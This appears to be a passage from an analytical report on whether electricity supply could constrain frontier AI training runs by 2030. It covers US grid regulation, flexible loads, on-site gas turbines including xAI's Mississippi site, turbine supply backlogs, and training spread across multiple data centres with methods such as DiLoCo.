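*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown 2% a year. Comparing these rates exaggerates the present problem, because data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% therefore adds demand equal to about 1% of total capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. At those rates, though, data centres' share would reach about 11% by 2030.

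Sceptics are probably right about the largest totals, since developers will never build much of what they have requested. But PJM barely met existing demand in July 2026, so even a small increase in its peak could cause trouble.

### The rules in late 2026

US rules on large loads are still changing, partly because federal and state regulators share authority over them. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states regulate local utilities and sales to final customers. A data centre that connects directly to the transmission grid involves both.

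In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or change them. FERC (2026) suggested defining large loads as new commercial or industrial customers with a peak load of at least 50 MW at one site. In its announcement, FERC listed five areas for reform: faster studies, fair cost allocation, data centres that share a site with a power plant, new services for flexible loads, and studies of power plants meant to serve nearby data centres.

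Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any grid operator's rules. The orders also left out regions without a grid operator. A separate federal rulemaking, which the Department of Energy started in October 2025, remains open for those regions, according to the law firm White & Case.

SPP has moved fastest. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) says that FERC approved SPP's study process for large loads in January 2026 and a conditional service in June. That service lets SPP interrupt a customer's supply when the grid is short of capacity.

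PJM proposed a similar arrangement, called "connect and manage", which would have let large loads without matching new generation connect sooner if they accepted cuts to their power supply when the system was under strain. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other operators filed new proposals on 16 November, so developers still do not know what terms PJM will offer most new sites.

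Data centres that share a site with a power plant are a partial exception. FERC directed PJM to offer them interruptible service until the necessary grid upgrades are complete (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

FERC has also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor about whether PJM can reject large loads. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro shared the monitor's concerns about prices and reliability but opposed rationing connections and wanted rules that bring new capacity online faster.

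Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority over rates and connections. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Large sites that connect after 2025 must also be able to reduce their load when an emergency would otherwise cause wider blackouts. The law addresses duplicate requests more directly than the federal orders do, but a $100,000 fee is trivial for a serious gigawatt project and may not deter speculators either.

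### Using the grid outside its peak hours

Power systems have enough plants to meet peak demand, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A flexible load, whose operator agrees to use less power when supply is short, could use that capacity without waiting for new plants.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible load existing US grids could take in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 regions that together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and treated each region's past seasonal peaks as its limit. The new load had to shrink whenever the total exceeded the limit:

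**cut in a given hour = existing demand + new load − limit** (or zero, if the result is negative)

If the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW, the new load must be cut by 2 GW in an hour when existing demand is 97 GW, but needs no cut when existing demand is 94 GW. Norris and colleagues increased the new load until the cuts added up to a chosen share of the energy that load would otherwise use in a year.

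| Energy given up each year | New load the grids could take | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most cuts would be partial. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours, or to cutting power by an average of 26% over 85 hours.

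The 76 GW exceeds EPRI's estimate of 50 GW for all US AI data centres in 2030, but it is not a forecast of what grids could connect, because Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits or how fast power plants can change their output. A region with spare generation may lack the transmission capacity to deliver it to a data centre. A consumer advocate told Utility Dive that power prices in the Chicago area went negative one recent winter because transmission limits kept surplus power from reaching other areas.

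A past peak is also an imperfect measure of what a grid can supply today. Plants break down, as many did in PJM's July 2026 heat wave, or shut down for maintenance, often in the milder months when a new constant load would rely on them.

Long cold spells could be harder to handle than summer afternoons. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, told POWER Magazine that data centres running around the clock were bringing the winter peak closer to the summer one and moving more of the risk into winter. A data centre that can cut its load for two hours may not be able to do that repeatedly through several freezing days.

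Customers also have to agree to be flexible. *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026) argues that those who do will get power sooner. High capacity prices alone have not produced much flexibility, since demand response (customers being paid to cut their use) fell by 277 MW in PJM's July auction. An earlier connection may be a better incentive for AI developers.

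### Can a training run pause?

A training run can technically stop and resume later. The software regularly saves the model's state, and the chips reload the latest copy after a stop. Developers often restart runs this way because hardware fails. Meta reported 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of training Llama 3.1 405B, almost nine a day.

A planned pause should lose less work than a failure, because the developer can save the model just before stopping. The main cost is idle hardware. If $22 billion of equipment lasts five years, each hour is worth:

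**$22 billion / (5 × 8,760 hours) = about $500,000**

A 1 GW site would save about $67,000 of electricity in that hour at the PJM forward prices of $66–68 per megawatt-hour that POWER Magazine reported. So pausing would cost over seven times as much as it saved, which helps explain why developers have little reason to stop at ordinary power prices.

Giving up 0.25% of the energy for five years is equivalent to losing about 4.6 days of full operation, and giving up 1% is equivalent to losing 18 days. In either case, a developer that got its power even a month earlier would gain more operating time than it lost, provided that the cuts stayed within the agreed limit.

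Developers can also slow the chips instead of stopping them, since a moderate cut in power reduces speed by a smaller proportion. In a synchronised run, they would have to slow all the chips together.

Partial power cuts have worked in small trials. In Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI and partners including Oracle and Nvidia reduced the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during high grid demand. The software slowed or paused flexible jobs while maintaining the performance of urgent ones. The cluster probably drew less than half a megawatt, and the software could choose which jobs to slow, an option it would not have with a single frontier run. Google also agreed that year to reduce some machine-learning work for two US utilities when demand is high. Neither case shows how a gigawatt training run would respond, but training runs regularly recover from failures,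 which suggests that software is not the main barrier to reducing their power.

Data centers can also relieve the grid without stopping computation by switching to backup generators. Skinner reports that grid operators can, as a last resort, seek emergency authority from the Department of Energy to make large customers switch.

### Why the power swings

A planned cut in power use can be gradual, but training also causes sudden changes in demand, because the chips switch between computing and exchanging results at the same time. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of an AI data centre's rated capacity within a second. At a 1 GW site, that would be more than 500 MW, the output of a medium-sized power plant.

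Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in the United States. When demand suddenly rises, they slow slightly until their controls add power. The initial rate of change is roughly:

**change in frequency per second = (power change × 60 Hz) / (2 × H × generating capacity running)**

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. With H at 4 seconds and 60 GW of capacity running, a 500 MW swing changes the frequency by about 0.06 Hz per second. One swing of that size is manageable because the Texas grid starts automatic emergency disconnections only when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz.

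Repeated swings in power demand are more worrying. Groups of generators in different parts of a grid naturally oscillate against each other, often over periods of one to ten seconds. A training cycle can have the same period, and its regular swings in demand could make the oscillation grow. Swings also disturb the local voltage and add wear to nearby turbines.

Batteries at the site can absorb the changes before they reach the grid. Suppose the load alternates between 500 MW and 1,000 MW every five seconds. To hold the grid's supply at 750 MW, a battery must deliver 250 MW for five seconds and then take it back:

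**250 MW × 5 seconds / 3,600 = 0.35 MWh**

The battery needs a high power rating but very little stored energy, so capacitors inside server racks can do some of the same work. Covering a two-hour shortage at the same 250 MW would take 500 MWh, more than a thousand times as much. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. These could also help the grid if operators had a reason to use them for that.

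Software can limit swings in power demand by capping peak power, raising and lowering the load gradually, or giving chips filler calculations while they wait. The filler keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. Nvidia combines power controls with energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks and claims this reduces peak grid demand by up to 30%.

Data centres can also disconnect from the grid without warning. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, removing 1,500 MW of demand. The protective equipment at each site worked as designed, but the sudden surplus of power forced grid operators to act. NERC has since issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, that requires action on such losses. NERC and PJM also sent FERC separate proposals on computing loads in November 2026 (Patel, 2026,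 *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Developers of gigawatt sites will increasingly need to show how their equipment behaves during faults, as well as how much power it needs.

### Who pays, and who agrees

Utilities have traditionally spread much of the cost of the grid over all their customers. That works badly when one customer needs upgrades for a gigawatt load and might cut its demand, leave or never connect. If a data centre is cancelled after its substation is built, the other customers have to pay for the substation.

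Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres in four grids paid 38% of the infrastructure costs associated with their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion. According to Arshad's account of the study, data centres also raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up about 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6–10% to the bill if passed on in full.

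The IEA argues that a steady new load such as a data centre can lower electricity prices in a region with spare supply, because it spreads the fixed costs of plants and lines over more electricity. PJM has no spare supply. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* reports an estimate of what data centres cost PJM's customers.

Federal officials now want large loads to pay more. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to charge large loads for the generation and infrastructure they need. FERC's June order noted the lack of a standard agreement making these customers bear the costs and risks of grid upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Utilities are also asking developers for more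 money upfront. AI companies can probably afford these charges, and larger deposits would help separate serious requests from speculative ones.

Money may not overcome local opposition, however. Arshad reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the result overstates national opposition. In a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which is a better measure, 61% of adults and 70% of those under 30 opposed new data centres in their area.

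A local rejection can delay a developer by years, even though it does not reduce the power available nationally. Grid studies apply to a particular place, and the substation and lines have to serve that place, so a developer that moves to another area usually has to submit a new connection request.

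## Can developers generate their own power instead?

Developers that cannot wait for the grid can build power plants beside their data centres. Some already do, nearly all in the United States and using natural gas. This can bring a site online sooner, but a developer ordering large turbines today would probably receive them too late for a training run at the start of 2030.

### How the options compare

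The gas turbine costs in the table are from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The other costs are rough.

| Option | Typical unit | Cost per kW | Availability before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 200–300 MW | $1,450–1,650 | waits of three to five years or more |
| Small gas turbines | 50–100 MW, or under 20 MW on trailers | $2,000–2,500 | months for some trailer units, longer for permanent ones |
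| Fuel cells | small modules | – | limited by a small industry |
| Solar with batteries | any size | about $9,000 for steady power | good where there is enough land |
| Existing nuclear plants | 800–1,900 MW | about $1,900 for one restart | few plants to choose from |
| New reactors | up to 300 MW for small designs | about $16,000 for the latest large ones | first small ones around 2030 |

Most projects use small turbines derived from jet engines, or large piston engines. Both start quickly, and a developer can add them a few at a time. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, which helps where limits on noise and air pollution are strict. Bloom Energy, a leading maker, planned to reach production of 2 GW of fuel cells a year in 2026, so supplying a 4 GW training run would take two years of its output at that rate.

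Solar panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average. Supplying a steady 1 GW therefore takes about 4 GW of panels, plus about 16 GWh of batteries for the hours without enough sun. At round prices of $1,200 per kW for panels and $250 per kWh for batteries, these would cost $8.8 billion. The site would buy no fuel for them, but it would still need another source of power in a cloudy week. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of demand hour by hour at a competitive cost, and that getting close to 100% usually costs more.

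Existing reactors already run around the clock, so when a developer buys their power, other customers need a replacement. Amazon, for example, has a contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already supplying the grid. Restarting a closed reactor adds supply. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 MW from Three Mile Island Unit 1, which its owner, Constellation, aims to restart in 2027. Constellation estimated in 2024 that the restart would cost $1.6 billion.

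New reactors will come too late for a model released at the start of 2030. Companies have announced 45 GW of small modular reactors for data centres, but the IEA expects the first commercial ones to start operating only around 2030. The newest large US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion and have a capacity of 2.2 GW.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, shows how fast on-site gas can be. Its first Memphis data centre started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. The company removed some of them once a 150 MW grid connection, backed by 150 MW of batteries, came online.

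For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the company brought in 18 trailer-mounted units in August 2025 and had 69 by July 2026. According to a lawsuit, the first 27 have a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. At the same average size, 69 would supply about 1.3 GW. xAI installed all 69 in less than a year, while a new substation alone can take more than three years.

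It did so without air permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI it needed none because the turbines were "mobile" (on trailers) and "temporary" (in place for less than 12 months). The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, asking for pollution controls and penalties. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) notes that the nearby community is predominantly Black. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Residents have brought a separate class action over the noise.

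The federal government sided with xAI in June (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026), but the court refused to end the case. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), she accepted that the state had told xAI about the exemption but held that the state's view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided on penalties or whether the turbines must stop.

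The penalties alone might not deter a developer. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation. Leaving 495 MW of equipment unused would cost about $6 million a day, assuming a gigawatt of idle hardware costs $500,000 an hour. An order to shut the turbines down would hurt xAI much more than the penalties.

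xAI plans to replace the trailers with a permanent 1.2 GW plant of 41 turbines. This plant has an air permit, which the NAACP (2026) and other groups have appealed. Supply problems have delayed the permanent turbines, so in July the state let 13 of the temporary ones run past their 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. Even the finished plant would be smaller than the roughly 1.7 GW that Colossus 2 can draw with cooling, so the site will need other sources as well.

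### Why a site without a grid connection must overbuild

A grid has hundreds of power plants, so the others can usually make up for one that breaks down, but an isolated site needs its own spare generators. The IEA reports that gas turbines are available for 85–95% of the year, after breakdowns and maintenance. It estimates that a 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3–1.7 GW of on-site capacity or more.

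Suppose the site uses 50 MW turbines and needs 20 of them to carry its full load. With 24 turbines at 85% availability, an average of 20.4 would be working. That sounds sufficient, but fewer than 20 would be working 29% of the time. If turbines fail independently, the probability that exactly k out of n are unavailable is

**C(n, k) × (1 − a)^k × a^(n − k)**

where a is the availability and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from n. Adding this up for every k greater than n − 20 gives the share of the year in which the site is short of power.

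| Turbines | Total capacity | Availability | Time short of 1 GW each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.1 GW | 95% | 830 hours |
| 26 | 1.3 GW | 95% | 2 hours |
| 24 | 1.2 GW | 85% | 2,500 hours |
| 32 | 1.6 GW | 85% | 3.5 hours |
| 34 | 1.7 GW | 85% | 25 minutes |

Data centres typically aim for at least 99.999% uptime, or about five minutes of interruption a year, so even 34 turbines would need some backup. The calculation also leaves out failures that hit every turbine at once. If the site relies on a single pipeline and that pipeline fails, spare turbines don't help, and the site needs stored fuel or diesel generators.

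Large turbines cost less per kilowatt, but each failure removes more power. A 1 GW site would need seven 300 MW turbines with 95% availability, or 2.1 GW in total, to be short of power for only about two hours a year. They would cost $3.0 billion, compared with $3.3 billion for 26 small ones, so the spares remove most of the large turbines' price advantage at this scale.

A site used only for training could manage with fewer spare turbines. With 22 turbines at 95% availability, it would often be one or two short but would lose only 0.6% of its energy over the year. A developer that could slow its chips during those hours might accept that loss. A site that also answers users' requests has less freedom to slow its chips.

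An isolated site must also handle the swings in a training run's power demand without the grid. The IEA cites a case in which the load of an AI training block rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A running jet-derived turbine can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50 MW unit would need almost a minute to match that increase, and batteries have to supply the difference until then.

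### The queue for turbines

Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years, according to the IEA. US customers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the world total. That implies worldwide orders of about 130 GW, more than twice the 50–60 GW that the leading makers can build in a year.

Data centres caused only part of the rush to order turbines. About 10% of the US orders were for plants that would power data centres directly. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand, where utilities may be ordering partly to meet that demand. Some buyers are ordering early because they fear longer waits.

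The IEA says waits for gas turbines now extend to five years or more. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). At 20 GW a year, that backlog is almost six years of production. Siemens Energy has lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It took 15 GW of new orders in one quarter, while EUCI puts its third-quarter shipments at 6 GW.

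A turbine ordered from Siemens Energy now could therefore arrive at the end of 2029, and the developer would still have to install it.

| Maker | Recent capacity per year | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW, targeted for mid-2026 | 24 GW by 2028, possibly 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 17 GW in 2024 | average of 22 GW in 2025–27, 30 GW by 2028–30 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | – | 30% more |
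| Caterpillar (small turbines) | 1.2 GW at its 2022 peak | 250% more by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells) | – | 2 GW by 2026 |
| Boom Supersonic (turbines) | – | 2 GW by 2028 |

The big gas turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they remember a long period of weak orders. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for expanding production beyond 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported. The company has since planned for 30 GW, but an analyst quoted by EUCI thinks it will follow through only if it secures enough orders. Siemens Energy's executives expect high demand to last, possibly through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

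New suppliers may help. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market. Caterpillar's small turbines, Boom's turbines and Bloom's fuel cells would together supply about 8 GW a year by 2030 if Caterpillar's increase starts from its 2022 peak. That is much less than the three largest makers produce, but AI developers mostly want this kind of equipment.

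### How much on-site power to expect by 2030

Companies have proposed more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres worldwide. The IEA expects only 15–27 GW to be in place by 2030, mostly in the United States. Some of that would be spare capacity, so the plants could serve 9–20 GW of demand. In the United States, on-site projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

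Satellite images support the lower figures. The IEA tracked 63 planned plants with a total capacity of 50 GW. By February 2026, 10% of that capacity was in site preparation, 11% had visible buildings, and around 5% was complete. Together these come to about 13 GW, just under the bottom of the forecast range. A year earlier, nearly 90% of the capacity was still in pre-construction, so the projects are progressing, and more projects that use small turbines still have time to start.

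The insurance broker Howden gives a far larger figure of about 110 GW off the grid, or up to 58% of data centres' power, though Arshad reports that Howden considers this unlikely. The figure is how much power data centres would have to get from outside the grid in 2030 to keep their share of US grid capacity at 5% if present growth continued. It implies total data-centre demand of about 190 GW, well above EPRI's high scenario. Meeting 110 GW of demand with 30–70% spare capacity would take 143–187 GW of turbines, or about three years of the leading makers' entire current output.

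The capacity that the IEA forecasts could serve 9–20 GW of demand, more than the 4–9 GW that the largest training run seems likely to need at the start of 2030. But many companies will share that capacity, and much of it will power inference. On-site gas could plausibly supply a gigawatt or two at several sites. Supplying 4 GW at one isolated site would take 5.2–6.8 GW of turbines.

### Can power be a limit when it is so cheap?

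Epoch AI argues that power is unlikely to hold developers back, because it costs little compared with chips and they will pay extra to get it sooner. The costs of a 1 GW site support the first part of that argument. The site's $22 billion of hardware costs $4.4 billion a year over five years. With an average load of 70%, as the IEA assumes, the site uses:

**1 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 6.1 TWh a year**

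| Source of power | Price per MWh | Cost per year | Relative to yearly hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, in the cheapest states | $60 | $0.37 billion | 8% |
| On-site gas, 20-year life | about $105 | $0.64 billion | 15% |
| On-site gas, IEA estimate | $180–220 | $1.1–1.35 billion | 25–31% |

The IEA estimate is for turbines with 85% availability and cheap American gas. The middle row uses the same assumptions for 1.7 GW of small turbines and spreads their cost over 20 years. The IEA's price is much higher, which suggests that the IEA assumes a shorter life or includes more equipment. A short life may be realistic if a developer needs the plant only until the grid connection arrives, although the developer could then keep the turbines as backup or sell them.

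Even at the IEA's prices, a developer might choose on-site gas to get power a year sooner. It would pay $3.7–4.9 billion more over five years than with the cheapest grid power, about as much as one year's use of the hardware. If it switched to the grid after two years, the extra cost would be only $1.5–2 billion. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, the IEA puts on-site power at $190–300 per MWh, which helps explain why nearly all the projects are American.

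Paying more does not get developers turbines that manufacturers have not yet built. xAI could afford to pay for faster delivery, and its permanent turbines still came late. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but most of the new capacity will arrive towards 2030, and those turbines will have to go to customers already in the queue.

A developer can still get generators sooner by buying a delivery slot from a utility or another company, or by paying more for smaller, less efficient machines. The turbines for an isolated 4 GW site would equal only 10–13% of US orders in 2025, so a single rich developer could probably outbid enough other buyers. The whole AI industry could not do this at once without taking turbines from utilities that need them to keep the grid reliable. The low cost of power relative to chips is therefore a good reason to expect the largest training run to get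 its electricity, but a weaker reason to expect the industry to avoid a shortage.

### Rules that require new supply

Some states now want large data centres to bring their own power whether or not the grid could serve them. In August 2026, Delaware became the first state to require this by law. *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (Delaware Governor's Office, 2026) says that large energy users must produce or secure all the power they need, including a share of renewable energy. Under a companion law, they will be the first to lose power in a grid emergency unless they supply their own generation.

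Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026), the requirement rises to 100% by the tenth year of operation, so a site opening in 2028 would have until about 2037 to meet it in full. The original bill required the power to be generated in Delaware, but News From The States reports that lawmakers loosened this condition before passing the bill. Since developers may "secure" power as well as produce it, they can probably comply through contracts instead of building a plant beside the data centre.

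Pennsylvania offers an incentive instead. *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power* (Howland, 2026) describes a permitting framework for loads above 25 MW that gives preferential treatment to applicants that commit to the state's standards for data centres. Faster permits may be worth more to a developer than the cost of the power. But rules like these send more buyers to the same turbine makers, so they will add little supply before 2030 unless developers choose solar, batteries or other equipment with shorter waits.

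## Can one training run be spread over several grids?

A developer that cannot get several gigawatts at one site could divide a training run among smaller sites on different grids and link them with optical fibre. Developers have done this with small models, and calculations suggest it would also work for the largest runs expected around 2030. Dividing the run makes the power easier to obtain, but the run still needs at least as much electricity in total as it would at one site.

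### How several sites train one model

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. In each step, the sites split a large batch of text, and each calculates gradients from its own part. They then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Developers already use this method between groups of chips inside a data centre.

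Chips may have to wait while the sites exchange gradients. The exchange takes roughly:

**exchange time = (parameters × bits per gradient) / bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km**

The first term is the time needed to send the data, and more fibre shortens it. The second is the time the signal takes to travel the distance between sites. Light in glass covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For sites joined in a ring, the distance is the length of the whole ring.

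Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model with 4 trillion parameters, using 16-bit gradients and steps of 5 seconds. The gradients come to 64 terabits, and light takes 5 milliseconds to cross the distance. If the exchange may add at most 5% to each step, or 250 milliseconds, 245 remain for sending the data:

**64 terabits / 0.245 seconds = 261 terabits per second (Tbps)**

The sites need that much bandwidth in each direction, which is more than the 200 Tbps capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. They can reduce this requirement by sending the gradients for the model's last layers while still calculating those for earlier layers. If they could spread the exchange over the whole training step, 13 Tbps would be enough.

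Distance limits a distributed run much less than bandwidth does. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop around the United States, where data would take 110 milliseconds to travel in each exchange. A 300-day run could still complete 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per step, it could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size Epoch AI expected for 2030.

Small-scale tests suggest that one training run can be spread over several grids. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. The test used about 3,000 GPUs, while xAI's Memphis site had 100,000 when it trained Grok 3.

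Companies already sell links with some of the necessary bandwidth. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 km apart. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026) gives the system's bandwidth as 136 Tbps and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds, almost all of which is the time light takes to travel the distance. If the 136 Tbps applies in each direction, the system could exchange the 64 terabits in about half a second, or 9% of a 5-second step.

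### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a plan for a training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300–800 MW of unused capacity, and a ring of dedicated fibre would connect the sites.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Total power | 10 GW |
| Length of the fibre ring | 4,800 km |
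| Chips | 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 GB200 racks |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active per token |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | 6,000 Tbps in each direction |

Dividing the data by the batch size gives 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. At 6,000 Tbps, the 1,150 terabits of gradients take 0.19 seconds to send, and light takes 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. The exchange would therefore add less than 5% to the training time, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

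The batch size is the least certain assumption. Beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to each step hardly improves the adjustment. Epoch AI extrapolated the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, and DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If the limit were 110 million, each step would last only 0.48 seconds and the same exchange could add 45% to the training time. More fibre could reduce this delay, but the signals' travel time alone would still add 5%.

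Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. The estimate leaves out the transceivers that convert signals between electricity and light. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. Even at $10,000 each, they would add only $3.5 billion, so the network would still be affordable.

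The case for the power supply is weaker. The plant with the most unused capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of its maximum output over a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data centre there would have to cut its load at those times. Most of the 23 plants are in PJM's region, which is already short of capacity. Epoch AI uses the plants as a rough guide to where power might be available, and doubts that these particular plants could commit so much capacity to data centres.

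Spreading the run makes such cuts easier to manage. If one grid is short of power, the developer can give the site there a smaller share of each batch while the other sites continue. Losing one average site out of 23 would remove about 4% of the computing capacity.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

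**shared update = average over all sites of (parameters before the H steps − parameters after them)**

They treat this average as a gradient and apply it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. All sites then continue from the same new parameters. In the example with 4 trillion parameters, an exchange every 100 steps with 4 bits per number would send 16 terabits every 500 seconds. Sending this evenly over the 500 seconds would take 32 gigabits per second (Gbps), about 1/400 of the 13 Tbps above.

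The original DiLoCo method sends the whole update at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and sends their updates at different times while training continues. The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also stops sites from waiting for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for the others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Sites can therefore use chips of different speeds, which helps a developer whose data centres opened in different years.

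*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2–5 Gbps of bandwidth between them, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In separate experiments, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary data parallelism. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps.

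The method also tolerates failures well. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single group that could drop failed chips and carry on.

Real chips seem to fail less often than those in Google's simulation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours at Meta, or one every 5.4 years for each GPU. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 do in the simulation. In simulated clusters near 220,000 chips, the single group did useful work 80–88% of the time and the eight groups 96–98%. The advantage of using eight groups is still worth having, but it is much smaller than the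 headline figures suggest.

Communicating less often can make training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that using DiLoCo on eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates this to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites, and the same trend gives about 1.8 for 23 sites. Google's nearly equal benchmark scores do not rule out such a penalty, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. Douillard and colleagues find that the gap narrows as models grow, but their comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters.

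A penalty of 1.5 is serious for a developer short of power, because making up for it would take 50% more energy. Epoch AI's 10 GW design avoids the penalty by including enough fibre to exchange gradients at every step. The fibre would cost a few billion dollars, much less than building 50% more data centres.

Sending fewer bits per number may be a better way to save bandwidth. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 km of fibre and found that sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 lets a link carry updates three times as fast. A single wavelength of light could then carry an update for 4 trillion parameters in about 25 seconds. But Reddy measured the 5-bit requirement on a model with only 22,000 parameters, so larger models may need more or fewer bits. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit per number early in training, but failed when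 even one in a million of the bits that set the scale of each group of numbers was wrong.

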